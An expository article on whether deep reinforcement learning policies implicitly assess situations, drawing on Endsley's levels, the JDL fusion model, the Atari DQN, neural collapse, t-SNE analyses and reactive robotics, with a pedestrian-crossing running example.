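# Implicit Situation Assessment in Deep Reinforcement Learning

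## Situation assessment and policies learned from raw input

Situation assessment means working out from sensor data which things are present, how they relate to one another and what they are likely to do next. Engineers who build command systems, pilot aids or driverless cars have usually written one component to do this and another to choose the action. Deep reinforcement learning instead trains a single neural network, by trial and error with a numerical reward, to turn raw sensor readings into actions without being given a definition of a situation. The question of implicit situation assessment is whether the network still works out the situation somewhere between its input and its output.

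*Reinforcement Learning Meets Cognitive Situation Management* (Salfinger, 2020) gives the example of a car coming up to a pedestrian crossing. The car must brake when a pedestrian is on the crossing or approaching it, but not when the pedestrian is leaving. The car's sensors would detect the same two objects in all three cases, a pedestrian and a crossing. Only the pedestrian's position and direction of movement differ, so even an accurate list of the objects in view is not enough to decide whether to brake.

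### Levels of assessment

The best-known account of situation awareness in people comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who defined the term in 1988. The US National Research Council's *Situation Awareness* (1998), a chapter in a study of how military simulations model human behaviour, calls Endsley's definition perhaps the most succinct of the many in use. The definition has three levels. Perception picks out the key elements in the surroundings. Comprehension combines them into a pattern that establishes the current situation in terms relevant to the task. Projection predicts how that situation will develop, which helps with short-term planning when time permits. For example, a driver perceives a pedestrian and a crossing, comprehends that the pedestrian is a step from the kerb and heading for the road, and projects that she will be in front of the car in two seconds.

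The Council also separates two terms that share an abbreviation. Situation awareness is a state of knowledge, and situation assessment is the process that produces it. (In writing about language models, "situational awareness" usually means a model's knowing that it is an AI under test, which is a different matter.)

Engineers developed a similar set of levels at about the same time. In the late 1980s, a group of government representatives and outside experts working under a US body, the Joint Directors of Laboratories, drew up what is now called the JDL model of data fusion. Data fusion means combining data from several sources to estimate the state of something. A short history by people who built and revised the model gives the levels in their later, less military form (International Society of Information Fusion [ISIF], 2023). The table shows these beside Endsley's levels and the crossing.

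| JDL level | What it estimates | Nearest level in Endsley | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, signals | Patterns in the raw measurements | Perception | Edges and moving patches in the camera image |
| 1, objects | The state of each thing by itself | Perception | A pedestrian with a position and a speed; a crossing |
| 2, situations | Relations among things | Comprehension | The pedestrian is approaching the crossing |
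| 3, impacts | Likely courses of events and outcomes | Projection | The pedestrian will be in the car's path in two seconds |
| 4, own system | The state of the assessing system itself | None | The camera has slipped out of alignment |

The model's developers do not treat the scheme as definitive ("We made it up", they write), and they warn against reading the level numbers as a fixed order of processing. Information may pass between any two levels. They add in a footnote that machine learning methods may infer situations directly from measurements, without first producing a list of objects.

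A module written for Level 2 puts out statements about relations. Steinberg, in *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* (2006), adapts a notation from Keith Devlin's work on logic and information, in which one unit of information has the form

$$(r, x_1, \dots, x_n, h, k, p).$$

This means that relation $r$ holds among the entities $x_1$ to $x_n$, at place $h$ and time $k$, with probability $p$. A situation is a set of such units. For the car, a module of this kind might output (approaching, pedestrian 1, crossing 1, north kerb, 14:02:07, 0.9), and the component that controls the brakes would take this line as input. An engineer could also read it to find out why the car braked.

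Steinberg argues that a system must estimate relations separately because it cannot, in general, derive them from the states of single objects. For example, we cannot infer whether x is married to y from the fact that x is healthy, wealthy and wise. Most relations of interest are also not directly observable, so a system has to infer them from the properties and actions of the related things. The crossing is one of the easier cases because position and velocity largely determine who is approaching what, although they do not show whether the pedestrian intends to cross.

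Some modules assign probabilities using a belief network, a graph whose nodes are variables and whose links carry conditional probabilities. The National Research Council describes one that infers whether an enemy force is making its main attack or only a supporting one. The links come from military doctrine. A main attack would include T-80 tanks with probability 0.99 and a supporting attack almost never would, so a confirmed sighting of a T-80 makes a main attack much more likely. The output is a probability for each hypothesis about what the enemy is doing, which a person can again read directly.

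A designer need not include an assessment step. The Council contrasts two ways of writing the rules for a simulated soldier or pilot. In the explicit way, one rule goes from events to a situation ("if events E occur, the situation is S"), and a second goes from S to an action. For instance, the program infers from an unknown aircraft's position and speed that it is probably a MiG-29, and from this that it probably carries missiles that need no further guidance after launch. Only then does it choose an action. The other way uses a single rule from events to action, as most of the military models that the Council reviewed did. In one trainer for small infantry units, the computer-controlled enemies kept a list of the soldiers they had detected and their locations, but could not infer that the soldiers belonged to one squad, so their responses were reflexive. The distinction between assessing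 a situation and reacting to events is thus older than deep learning, and in a hand-written program anyone can tell which is happening by reading the rules.

### States, rewards and beliefs

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment step by step. At each step, the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ and returns a numerical reward $r$. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of rewards, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state and reward. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action.

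A policy, written $\pi$, maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Its value function gives the total reward that an agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows the policy from there:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t \,\middle|\, S_0 = s\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away has about 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. Learning is a search, guided only by the reward, for a policy with the highest possible value.

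Two different states in this sense can represent the same situation on the road, as when they differ only in the colour of the pedestrian's coat. Salfinger remarks that reinforcement learning researchers have given little thought to where the set of states comes from. In a board game, the programmer supplies the exact position of every piece, but in a robot the "state" may be only the latest sensor readings, which leaves the system to do all the work that the JDL model divides among its levels.

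Sensor readings also tend to leave things out. A still photograph of the crossing does not show whether a pedestrian at the kerb has just arrived or is about to walk away. The partially observable Markov decision process covers such cases. Here the agent never receives the state itself, only an observation $o$, which occurs with probability $O(o \mid s)$ when the state is $s$. It has to act on its history, meaning all its observations and actions so far. The belief state condenses that history into a probability distribution over the states the environment might now be in. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, give the rule for updating it. Write $T(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. If the belief was $b$, the agent takes action $a$ and then observes $o'$, the new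 belief, for a finite set of states, is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o' \mid s')\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o' \mid s'')\,\sum_{s} T(s'' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}.$$

The sum in the numerator is the prediction obtained by applying the environment's dynamics to the old belief. The factor in front of it weights each predicted state by how probable the new observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

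Suppose that the car's sensor reads a pedestrian's heading correctly 80% of the time, and that the pedestrian turns around between one step and the next with probability 0.1, whatever the car does. The car initially treats "approaching" and "leaving" as equally likely. A first reading of "approaching" raises the probability that the pedestrian is approaching to 0.8. The pedestrian may turn before the next step, which lowers the probability to 0.74, and a second reading of "approaching" raises it to 0.92.

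The belief state is a sufficient statistic for optimal action, so an agent that has it can discard the rest of the history and still act optimally. Computing it requires the true $T$ and $O$, which the agent seldom has, and even with them the calculation is generally intractable when the set of states is large or continuous. As Lambrechts and colleagues note, practical algorithms therefore learn directly from the history.

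### From pixels to actions: the Atari network

The deep Q-network, which Google DeepMind published in 2015, is an early and thoroughly documented end-to-end policy. It learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s. In *From Pixels to Actions*, two of its developers, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), illustrate the problem with the game Breakout. People learn the game quickly because they already know how a ball bounces off a wall, whereas the network had only the pixels, the controls and the score to learn from.

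*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) gives the full design. A preprocessing step turns each colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels into a grey image of 84 by 84, and the four most recent images are stacked to form the input. They are stacked because the games are partially observable. A single still of a ball game doesn't show which way the ball is flying, and the paper says of these games in general that it is "impossible to fully understand the current situation from only the current screen". Four frames show motion, but the network has no memory from one decision to the next, so nothing older than those frames reaches it.

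The stack of 28,224 numbers then passes through four hidden layers, the stages between input and output. The numbers a layer produces are called its activations. The first three layers are convolutional: they slide small filters across their input and record how strongly each filter responds at each place. The first layer has 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels. The second has 64 filters of 4 by 4 and the third has 64 of 3 by 3, each applied to the previous layer's output. The fourth hidden layer has 512 units, each connected to every activation in the third. The output layer produces one number for each of the 4 to 18 actions a game allows.

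Each of those numbers estimates an action value, $Q(s, a)$: the discounted reward to expect from taking action $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The policy is simply to take the action with the highest estimate, apart from a small share of random moves. For training, the program keeps a store of the last million frames of play and draws past steps from it at random. For each step it compares the network's estimate $Q(s, a)$ with

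$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

the reward that actually followed plus the discounted value of the best next action, and it adjusts the network's weights to narrow the gap. (A slightly older copy of the network supplies the second term, to keep the learning stable.) The method is model-free. At no point does it build an estimate of $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, the function that describes how the game works.

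Mnih and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the same design on each of 49 games, using 50 million frames per game, or about 38 days of play. In 29 of the games, it reached more than 75 per cent of a professional human tester's score. The only information they gave it was that the input was a set of images, how many actions there were but not what they did, the score, and the number of lives left. No output is labelled as an object, a relation or a forecast, and the training did not require one. In JDL terms, the system takes Level 0 material as input and outputs a choice of action.

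### The question

A network of the same design could control a car, taking camera frames as input and producing one value for braking and another for driving on. Suppose that after training, the car brakes for the pedestrian on the crossing and the one approaching it, but drives on past the one leaving it. The network's outputs differ between these cases, so something inside it must differ too, and the disagreement is about what that is.

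Salfinger proposes that the hidden layers assess the situation themselves, so that some internal state represents that the pedestrian is approaching and the rest of the network acts on it. A sceptical view is that the policy only reacts, linking patterns in the image to actions that earned reward in training, much as the infantry trainer's rules link events to actions, without representing the approach itself. A third view is that the network distinguishes situations only as far as reward requires. It would then distinguish the leaving pedestrian from the others, but might well treat "on the crossing" and "approaching" as the same, since the car brakes for both.

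## The case that hidden layers assess the situation

Salfinger reasons that a controller that maps sensor readings straight to actions should suit reflexive tasks such as walking or handling an object. Yet by 2020 deep reinforcement learning had produced agents that seemed to play strategically in Atari games, the strategy game StarCraft II and a simulated game of hide-and-seek. In the hide-and-seek experiment, OpenAI trained two teams against each other. The teams learned to use objects as tools, and the experimenters identified six strategies and counter-strategies. Strategic play seems to depend on understanding the situation, and these agents had no module for that, so the network must assess the situation somewhere between its input and its output.

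Salfinger calls this "self-taught information fusion". Training replaces the work engineers do to design the JDL levels. Each layer builds a somewhat more abstract representation from the output of the layer below, and the last hidden layer provides what the output layer needs to choose an action. The hidden representations would then be the agent's set of situations, the $S$ that is assumed in the definition of a Markov decision process. On this account, the network learns which situations there are while it learns what to do in each.

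The claim that agents assess situations internally is inferred from their strategic play. In a footnote on the Atari agents, Salfinger writes that because they received only the last four frames, they "had to perform the entire processing", from reconstructing objects to understanding the state of the game. This follows only if the agents had no other way to earn their scores, and the same paper allows that they may have had one. An agent driven by reward need not understand how a situation is composed, since it can "simply establish an associative memory of situations and actions" that earned reward before.

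Salfinger has further reservations. Observers can see only an agent's actions, so when it fails, it is hard to tell whether it misperceived, misunderstood, mispredicted or just chose badly. Neural networks also seemed to have trouble learning relations, which distinguish one situation from another. Some agents failed after slight changes to the environment they had trained in, as if they had memorised its particular states. Even the hide-and-seek agents did well on only some of the five new tasks that OpenAI gave them. Salfinger therefore offers implicit assessment as a hypothesis and proposes testing it by checking whether different sensor inputs that show the same state of affairs lead to the same internal representation. Salfinger thought the tools available in 2020 were too weak for this.

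The reward also affects how much a network could learn about situations. Salfinger suggests writing it as

$$R = -\delta(S_t, S_g),$$

where $\delta$ measures how far the current situation $S_t$ is from the goal situation $S_g$. The reward reaches its maximum of zero when the two coincide. With a reward like this, somebody has already assessed the situation in order to compute $\delta$, and the network gets the benefit during training. An Atari score is much less informative. It goes up when a brick breaks, and the network has to find out from the pixels what led to that.

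### How an error at the output changes the early layers

A network without hidden layers could not do this in most games. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) points out that such networks map similar inputs to similar outputs. In control problems, similar inputs often require different outputs. In the Atari game Seaquest, for example, the player steers a submarine, rescues divers and has to surface for air. Surfacing with a diver on board refills the oxygen, but surfacing without one costs a life, and only a few pixels show whether a diver is on board. Inputs that look quite different, such as images of pedestrians in different coats, can also require the same action.

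Hidden units help by changing which inputs count as similar. The standard small example, which Rumelhart and colleagues also use, is the exclusive-or problem, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of the two inputs gives this output, but adding a hidden unit that is 1 only when both inputs are 1 solves the problem. The sum of the inputs minus twice the hidden unit is 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

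Here a person chose the hidden unit, but back-propagation finds such units from errors alone. *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (Rumelhart et al., 1986) describes how repeated small corrections to the weights make hidden units "come to represent important features of the task domain", although nobody specifies those features.

In the Atari network, the procedure starts from the output layer, which is linear. If $h$ is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, the estimated value of action $a$ is

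$$Q(s, a) = w_a \cdot h + b_a,$$

where $w_a$ holds one weight per hidden unit and $b_a$ is a constant. Everything below this layer has the job of providing a good $h$. *Representation Learning*, a chapter in the textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, describes networks trained on labelled examples in the same way: the last layer is typically a linear classifier, and the rest of the network learns to provide a representation to it.

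Suppose that the agent takes action $a$ and the target for its value, computed from the reward that followed, is $y$. The error is $e = Q(s, a) - y$, and training tries to reduce $\tfrac{1}{2}e^2$. Let $h_k$ be the activations of hidden layer $k$, $W_k$ the weights leading into it and $g_k$ the rate at which the loss changes with each of its activations. For the last hidden layer $L$, and then for each layer going down,

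$$g_L = e\, w_a, \qquad g_{k-1} = W_k^{\top}(m_k \odot g_k).$$

The list $m_k$ contains a 1 for each unit of layer $k$ that was active and a 0 for each that was not, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. (This is for units that output zero when their input is negative, as those of the Atari network do.) Finally, each layer's weights change by

$$\Delta W_k = -\eta\,(m_k \odot g_k)\,h_{k-1}^{\top},$$

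where the learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number.

Suppose the network underestimates the value of braking. A last-layer unit with a positive weight to "brake" should then have been more active, and the first formula assigns it a share of the error in proportion to that weight. The second formula passes this share back to the units that provide that unit's input. In the first layer, the error adjusts small filters over the pixels towards responses that would have improved the estimate. A filter that reacts to leftward motion grows stronger if it helps to predict reward, and so does a filter that reacts to an irrelevant mark that happened to accompany reward. The procedure can therefore build features of the situation when they improve the estimates, as the argument requires, but it does not favour them over other features that predict reward.

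### The pedestrian crossing as a small network

A network for the pedestrian crossing can be small enough to work through by hand. Let the crossing extend from −2 to 2 metres along the pedestrian's path, and let the input be the pedestrian's position in two frames taken half a second apart. Call the later position $x$. One hidden unit takes the difference $v$ between the two positions. Another adds four times that difference to the current position,

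$$p = x + 4v,$$

which is where the pedestrian will be in two seconds at a steady pace. Two further units measure how far inside the crossing each position lies:

$$c = \max(0,\; 2 - |x|), \qquad f = \max(0,\; 2 - |p|).$$

The output is a braking score, $c + f$. The car brakes if the score is above zero, which happens when the current or projected position is inside the crossing.

| Value in the network | Level in Endsley | Approaching | On the crossing | Leaving |
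|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions in the two frames | Perception | −3.0, −2.5 | 0, 0.5 | 2.5, 3.0 |
| Difference $v$ | Perception | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Inside now, $c$ | Comprehension | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Projected position $p$ | Projection | −0.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Inside in two seconds, $f$ | Projection | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Braking score | (choice of action) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The difference is 0.5 in all three cases, so motion alone does not separate them. The unit $c$ relates the pedestrian to the crossing, which makes it a simple case of comprehension. The network represents "approaching" only through $c$ and $f$ together, as outside now and inside soon, so part of its comprehension depends on the projection.

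The factor of four is a weight that back-propagation can find. Suppose it is currently 2. For the approaching pedestrian, the projected position $p$ is then −2.5 + 2 × 0.5 = −1.5, which gives $f = 0.5$ and a braking score of 0.5. If the rewards imply a target score of 1.5, the error is −1. To get the gradient for the motion weight, we multiply the error by the effect of $f$ on the score (1), the effect of $p$ on $f$ (1, since a larger $p$ here puts the pedestrian further inside) and the effect of the weight on $p$ (0.5, the value of $v$). The gradient is −0.5, so with a learning rate of 1, the weight rises from 2 to 2.5, the projected position moves to −1.25 and the score rises to 0.75. Further steps move the weight towards 4.

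The error for the pedestrian on the crossing moves the weight in the same direction. With the weight at 2, the network projects a position of 1.5, still inside, and the score is 2.0, which is 0.5 too high. The gradient is −0.25. The leaving pedestrian adds nothing to the gradient because the score is already right. The errors at the output are enough to set the two-second horizon, without anyone specifying how far ahead the network should look.

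This works neatly because the network was wired in advance, with one free weight in a useful place. A trained policy has no labelled units, and if it makes a projection at all, it may spread it over hundreds of them. Experiments with the puzzle game Sokoban have since looked for projections inside trained agents. A much simpler rule, which ignores motion and brakes if the current position is below 2, also gets all three cases right. The two solutions differ for a pedestrian who has just left on the other side, with positions −2.0 and −2.5. The network projects −4.5 and drives on, whereas the position rule brakes. If everybody in training crosses from left to right, an observer cannot tell from the reward or the car's behaviour which of the two has been learned.

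### Why inputs with equal action values move together

The test that Salfinger proposes, whether different inputs from one situation lead to one representation, has a partial answer in the mathematics of the last layer. Take two inputs that call for the same action values, however different they look, and let $d$ be the difference between their activations in the last hidden layer. Let $W$ be the matrix of output weights, with one row per action. As a simplification, hold $W$ still, let training move the activations directly, and correct the values of all the actions at once. One gradient step on both inputs then changes the difference to

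$$d_{\text{new}} = d - \eta\, W^{\top} W d.$$

The product $Wd$ is the difference between the two sets of estimated values. As long as these estimates differ, a small enough step shrinks the part of $d$ that makes them differ. The formula does not include the inputs' appearance, so the colour of a coat keeps two inputs apart in these directions only if it changes the values of the actions.

The part of $d$ that has no effect on the output stays as it is. The approaching pedestrian gives ($c$, $f$) = (0, 1.5) and the pedestrian on the crossing gives (1.5, 0). The output only adds the two numbers, so it is the same for both points, and its error does not pull them together. The Atari network has far more directions that have no effect on the action values. It has 512 units feeding at most 18 outputs, which leaves at least 494 such independent directions.

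Weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, puts a second pressure on those directions if the training includes it. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict continuous targets in six data sets. One of these paired camera images from a driving simulator with the speed and steering angle that a human driver chose. The last-layer activations fell almost entirely into a space with as many dimensions as there were targets. When speed was the only target, they came close to a single line. This did not happen without weight decay, but a very small amount was enough to cause it. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) had reported a similar effect in classifiers, where the activations for all images of a class end up at nearly the same point.

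Rangamani and Unal (2026), who used some of the same robot and driving data, found in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* that the layers just below the last can collapse as well, and that layers near the output were the most likely to. This makes the last hidden layer a doubtful place to look for a full assessment. If a network did distinguish a pedestrian who is approaching from one already on the crossing, and the two call for equal values, the distinction may be present in the middle layers and mostly gone by the last.

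All of these networks had fixed correct answers to learn from. In reinforcement learning, the targets change as the policy improves, and the agent's choices determine which states it sees. In *Imitate Optimal Policy*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for collapse in policies trained by reward. In a tiny grid world where each action was best in the same number of states and the agent visited all states equally often, states with the same best action converged to nearly the same activations. A similar pattern appeared in a car-racing game, but not in Breakout or Pong. The researchers suggest uneven sampling and incomplete exploration as reasons for its absence. Equal values thus draw inputs together, but in ordinary games this convergence can be far from complete.

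Groups that form by action or value are also not necessarily groups of situations. The nearest thing to groups of situations appears in *Control-oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation* (Qi, Yin and Yang, 2024), which describes networks trained to copy expert demonstrations from images. In Lunar Lander, which has four discrete actions, the image features clustered by action. In a second task, the network used continuous movements to push a T-shaped block onto a target. Qi, Yin and Yang sorted the images into eight classes, according to whether the target lay to the left or right of the block, above or below it, and turned clockwise or anticlockwise from it. The features clustered by these classes, but not by classes based on the similarity of the output movements.

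The position of a target relative to a block is a relation in the JDL sense, so clustering by that position is better evidence of learned situations than clustering by value. But the position also largely determines what the expert does next. Qi and colleagues found much the same clustering when they sorted the images by how the expert then moved the block, so it is unclear whether the features represent where the target is or which way to push.

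### Maps of the last hidden layer

The early evidence on reinforcement learning agents came from pictures, including one in the 2015 paper on the Atari network by Mnih and colleagues. They recorded the activations of the last hidden layer during Space Invaders and used a method called t-SNE to reduce each list of 512 numbers to a point on a flat map. t-SNE tries to keep close neighbours in the original space close together on the map, and gives much less weight to larger distances. Game states with similar values tended to lie together, even when the screens looked rather different. Salfinger cites this as a sign of abstraction driven by the underlying game situation.

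A second map combined two hours of the agent's play with thirty minutes of a person's. Points from the two sources formed overlapping clusters, so the network grouped the person's states much as it grouped its own. This counts against the idea that it had merely stored its own games. The grouping by value is weaker evidence, since training pushes states with equal values together even when the situations are quite different.

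*Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) is the most detailed study of such maps. The researchers trained the same kind of network on Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman and recorded its last-layer activations for 120,000 game states. They reduced the 512 activations for each state to 50 numbers with a standard linear method, then to two or three with t-SNE. They coloured the resulting points by features extracted from the game, such as the ball's position or the amount of oxygen left, and examined the clusters by hand.

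In Breakout, the clusters matched the stages of a good strategy, in which the agent digs a tunnel through the bricks at the left side and then keeps the ball bouncing above them. States from the digging stage formed three clusters, which differed in the ball's position and direction. Once the agent had finished the tunnel, the states that followed fell in a different group of clusters and did not return to the first three. One cluster contained only states produced by a bug in the emulator, which sometimes let the ball through a tunnel that was not yet open. The network gave these states the same high values as states with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues take this as evidence that the representation reflects how the game works as well as what the pixels look like.

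The results for Seaquest were more mixed. The clusters separated states with high and low oxygen, and those with and without a diver on board. But the estimated value did not rise when the agent had picked up a diver or when one was within reach, and the agent sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies. Its value estimates and actions therefore gave little sign that it had learned the purpose of divers. The agent scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts.

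The same paper has evidence that some of the apparent structure may come from a superficial cue, the score display. Saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the estimated value, showed that the network was using the score's digits. In Breakout the score rises with every broken brick, so states from the same stage of the game have similar scores on the screen. The second screen of bricks differs from the first only in the score, and the best networks of the time stopped at around 450 points, close to the 448 that one screen is worth. Zahavy and colleagues suggested training an agent without the score pixels to find out how much they matter.

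An orderly plot of hidden activations may also have little to do with the policy's training. McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, studied a simulated robot arm that learned to pick up an object. In plots of the trained policies, states with similar rewards lay close together. The plot of an untrained network with random weights was about as orderly when the network received camera images already compressed by a separate, trained network. An untrained network that received the raw images showed no such order. This is mildly encouraging for policies that learn from pixels, because their order did come from training. It also shows that a plot of a trained policy means little unless it is compared with one of an untrained network.

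t-SNE itself can also distort the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that any well-clustered t-SNE map could have come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters, and gives an example in which points that are nearly all the same distance apart produce two clear clusters. In one test in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026), the method correctly separated two groups of points from a 20-dimensional sphere but scrambled the arrangement within each group. The gaps between clusters in the Atari maps are therefore poor evidence of sharp boundaries between situations. The evidence that the clusters differ in oxygen or in the direction of the ball is stronger, because the researchers took those features from the game and not from the map.

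A difference in activations may not affect what the agent does. A map of activations shows variation in directions that don't affect the output as readily as in the few that determine the action. To find out whether a policy uses what the map shows, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the action changes.

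## The case that policies only react

In the 1980s and 1990s, several researchers argued that much competent behaviour needs no internal description of the situation, and they cited working machines as evidence. None of these machines was a trained neural network, but the arguments also apply to trained networks.

### Robots that use the world as their model

*Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that worked without a map, at a time when such robots usually built a map from sensor data, planned a route on it and then moved. Brooks's robots ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. Several layers controlled each robot in parallel, and each layer had its own connection from sensors to motors. In one robot, the lowest layer used sonar readings to move the robot away from anything nearby. A second layer made it wander by choosing a new heading every ten seconds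 or so. A third looked for distant places and steered towards them, while the lowest layer went on avoiding obstacles. The layers exchanged little information, and none produced a description of the scene for the others to use.

A stored model can go out of date, so Brooks has the robot use the world as its own model and look again for current information. Brooks also argues that people read representations into such machines. Someone who watches the robot go around a chair and head for a doorway will say that it knows about the chair and wants to reach the door, but no part of the robot corresponds to that knowledge. The same objection applies to Salfinger's inference from strategic play, since the strategy may exist only in the observer's description.

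The third layer fits Brooks's argument less well. When the lowest layer pushes the robot off course, the third has to correct for the detour, so it must keep track of where the goal lies. That is far less than a map, but it represents a place the sensors may not be detecting at that moment. The robots are good evidence that one central model is unnecessary, but weaker evidence against small internal states that each carry a relevant fact. A hidden layer could assess a situation using such states.

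### Pengi and the bee that is chasing me

In the arcade game Pengo, the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. The bees kill the penguin if they get close, and both sides can kick blocks to make them slide (Spector, *Situated Activity*). *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) presents a program that plays this game without an explicit model of the world, although its activity looks planned.

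A conventional program would name every object and store facts about it, such as the coordinates of bee 3 and block 12. Pengi uses descriptions tied to what the penguin is doing, such as "the bee that is chasing me" or "the block I am about to kick". If another bee takes over the chase, the first description applies to that bee, and the program does not need to distinguish it from the previous one.

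Pengi became a standard example of a reactive system, but its creators did not see it that way. *Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989) calls it a common misapprehension that Pengi is reactive, because its visual system keeps some information from one moment to the next, so the program can act differently on identical sensor readings. *Writing and Representation* (Agre, 1988) criticises the notion of a world model but looks for another view of representation, with a sheet of written instructions as its prototype. *Situated Action* (Vera and Simon, 1993) argues that the systems usually cited as alternatives to symbolic AI are "thoroughly symbolic (and representational)". Vera and Simon count a pattern as a symbol if a system can use it to access what it designates. On this account, even an unplanned response can involve symbols, because the system first has to encode its sensor input.

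Few systems with selective responses would fail so broad a criterion, but Pengi also meets a stricter one. "The bee that is chasing me" expresses a relation between a bee and the penguin that matters to the task, and the program's action depends on it, which makes it comprehension in Endsley's sense. The infantry trainer was the reverse case, since it listed soldiers without relating them. Pengi shows that an agent can do without a world model, yet it does seem to assess its situation. So a researcher who finds no complete map of the scene in a network's hidden layers has not shown that the network only reacts.

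### The steam-engine governor

In 1995, the philosopher Timothy van Gelder made a similar argument about a much simpler machine, James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine's flywheel turns a spindle that carries two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends. When the engine speeds up, the arms rise and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. A computer doing this job might measure the speed, compare it with the target and calculate how far to move the valve, but Watt's device has no such steps.

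If the arms have length $l$ and the spindle turns at rate $\Omega$, their angle $\theta$ from the vertical obeys

$$\ddot\theta = \Omega^2 \sin\theta\cos\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\dot\theta,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $r$ measures friction. At a constant speed, the raised arms settle where $\cos\theta = g/(l\Omega^2)$. With arms half a metre long, this gives about 38 degrees at 5 radians per second and 57 degrees at 6, so the angle indicates the speed. When the speed changes, the arms lag behind it, and meanwhile they are already moving the valve and so changing the speed again.

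Van Gelder argues that the angle of the governor's arms does not represent the engine's speed. He objects that standard explanations of the governor don't mention representation, that correlation is not enough for representation, and that the angle lags behind the speed, so the two correlate properly only at equilibrium. His deepest objection is that speed and angle continuously determine each other, a relationship he considers too complex to describe as one thing standing for another. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replies that a state represents something if another part of the system uses it for the information it carries. The flywheel's speed cannot operate the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form that the valve could use. The lag means that the arms briefly misrepresent the speed, but representations can be wrong, just as a radiation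 alarm that has only ever given false alarms still stands for a leak. Bechtel also sees no reason why one thing cannot stand for another while the two influence each other.

Bechtel's reply is convincing, but it gives little support to the view that networks assess situations. The arm angle stands for one quantity and expresses no relation among objects. If that is enough for representation, most useful hidden units in a purely reactive policy would count as representations too. The governor is still a good example of control without situation assessment, but its task is easy because the quantity it controls constantly acts on it. A theorem likewise shows that agents with only immediate goals need no world model. Bechtel notes that other philosophers see a stronger case for representation in "representation hungry" tasks such as long-range planning, where the relevant objects are absent.

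The pedestrian crossing becomes a task of this kind if a parked van hides the pedestrian. Once she is behind it, the camera frames may be the same as if nobody were there, and a policy that uses only the current frames must then treat the two cases alike. To brake only when someone has walked behind the van, the policy must retain information from earlier frames, and by Bechtel's criterion this information would stand for the pedestrian.

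A defender of the reactive view can get around this by letting the agent leave a trace in the world. Suppose the car slows down when the pedestrian first appears, and its speed is one of the policy's inputs. The low speed can then trigger continued caution after she has disappeared. The car would seem to remember her, although the policy stores nothing. This works only if the trace is specific enough. If the car also slows down for potholes, its speed doesn't show whether anybody is behind the van.

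### Policies as associative memories

Applied to deep networks, the reactive view says that training stores associations between inputs and rewarded actions, a possibility that Salfinger allows for. The Atari network has about 1.7 million weights in which to store them. Its output layer even has the form of an associative memory. With $h(s)$ for the last-layer activations on input $s$, the value of action $a$ is $w_a \cdot h(s) + b_a$, as before. If a training step on input $s_i$ has error $e_i$, it changes $w_a$ by $-\eta\, e_i\, h(s_i)$. Suppose for simplicity that the lower layers stay fixed and $w_a$ starts at zero. Then after training,

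$$Q(s,a) = b_a - \eta \sum_i e_i\, h(s_i)\cdot h(s),$$

where the sum covers the steps in which the agent took action $a$. Each past input adds its own correction, weighted by how similar its activations are to the current ones. If braking turned out better than expected in similar cases, the errors $e_i$ were negative and the estimated value of braking goes up.

Researchers have also built such a memory outside a network. Salfinger describes work by Somers and colleagues, who trained an agent on a small task from StarCraft II. They then tested whether a separate model could predict the agent's actions by retrieving the most similar earlier state of the agent's last hidden layer.

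But the formula compares hidden activations rather than images. The memory retrieves past scenes with an approaching pedestrian if the hidden layers respond to whether one is approaching, but scenes that looked similar if they respond mainly to colour and brightness. A policy can therefore be an associative memory at its output and still assess the situation in earlier layers.

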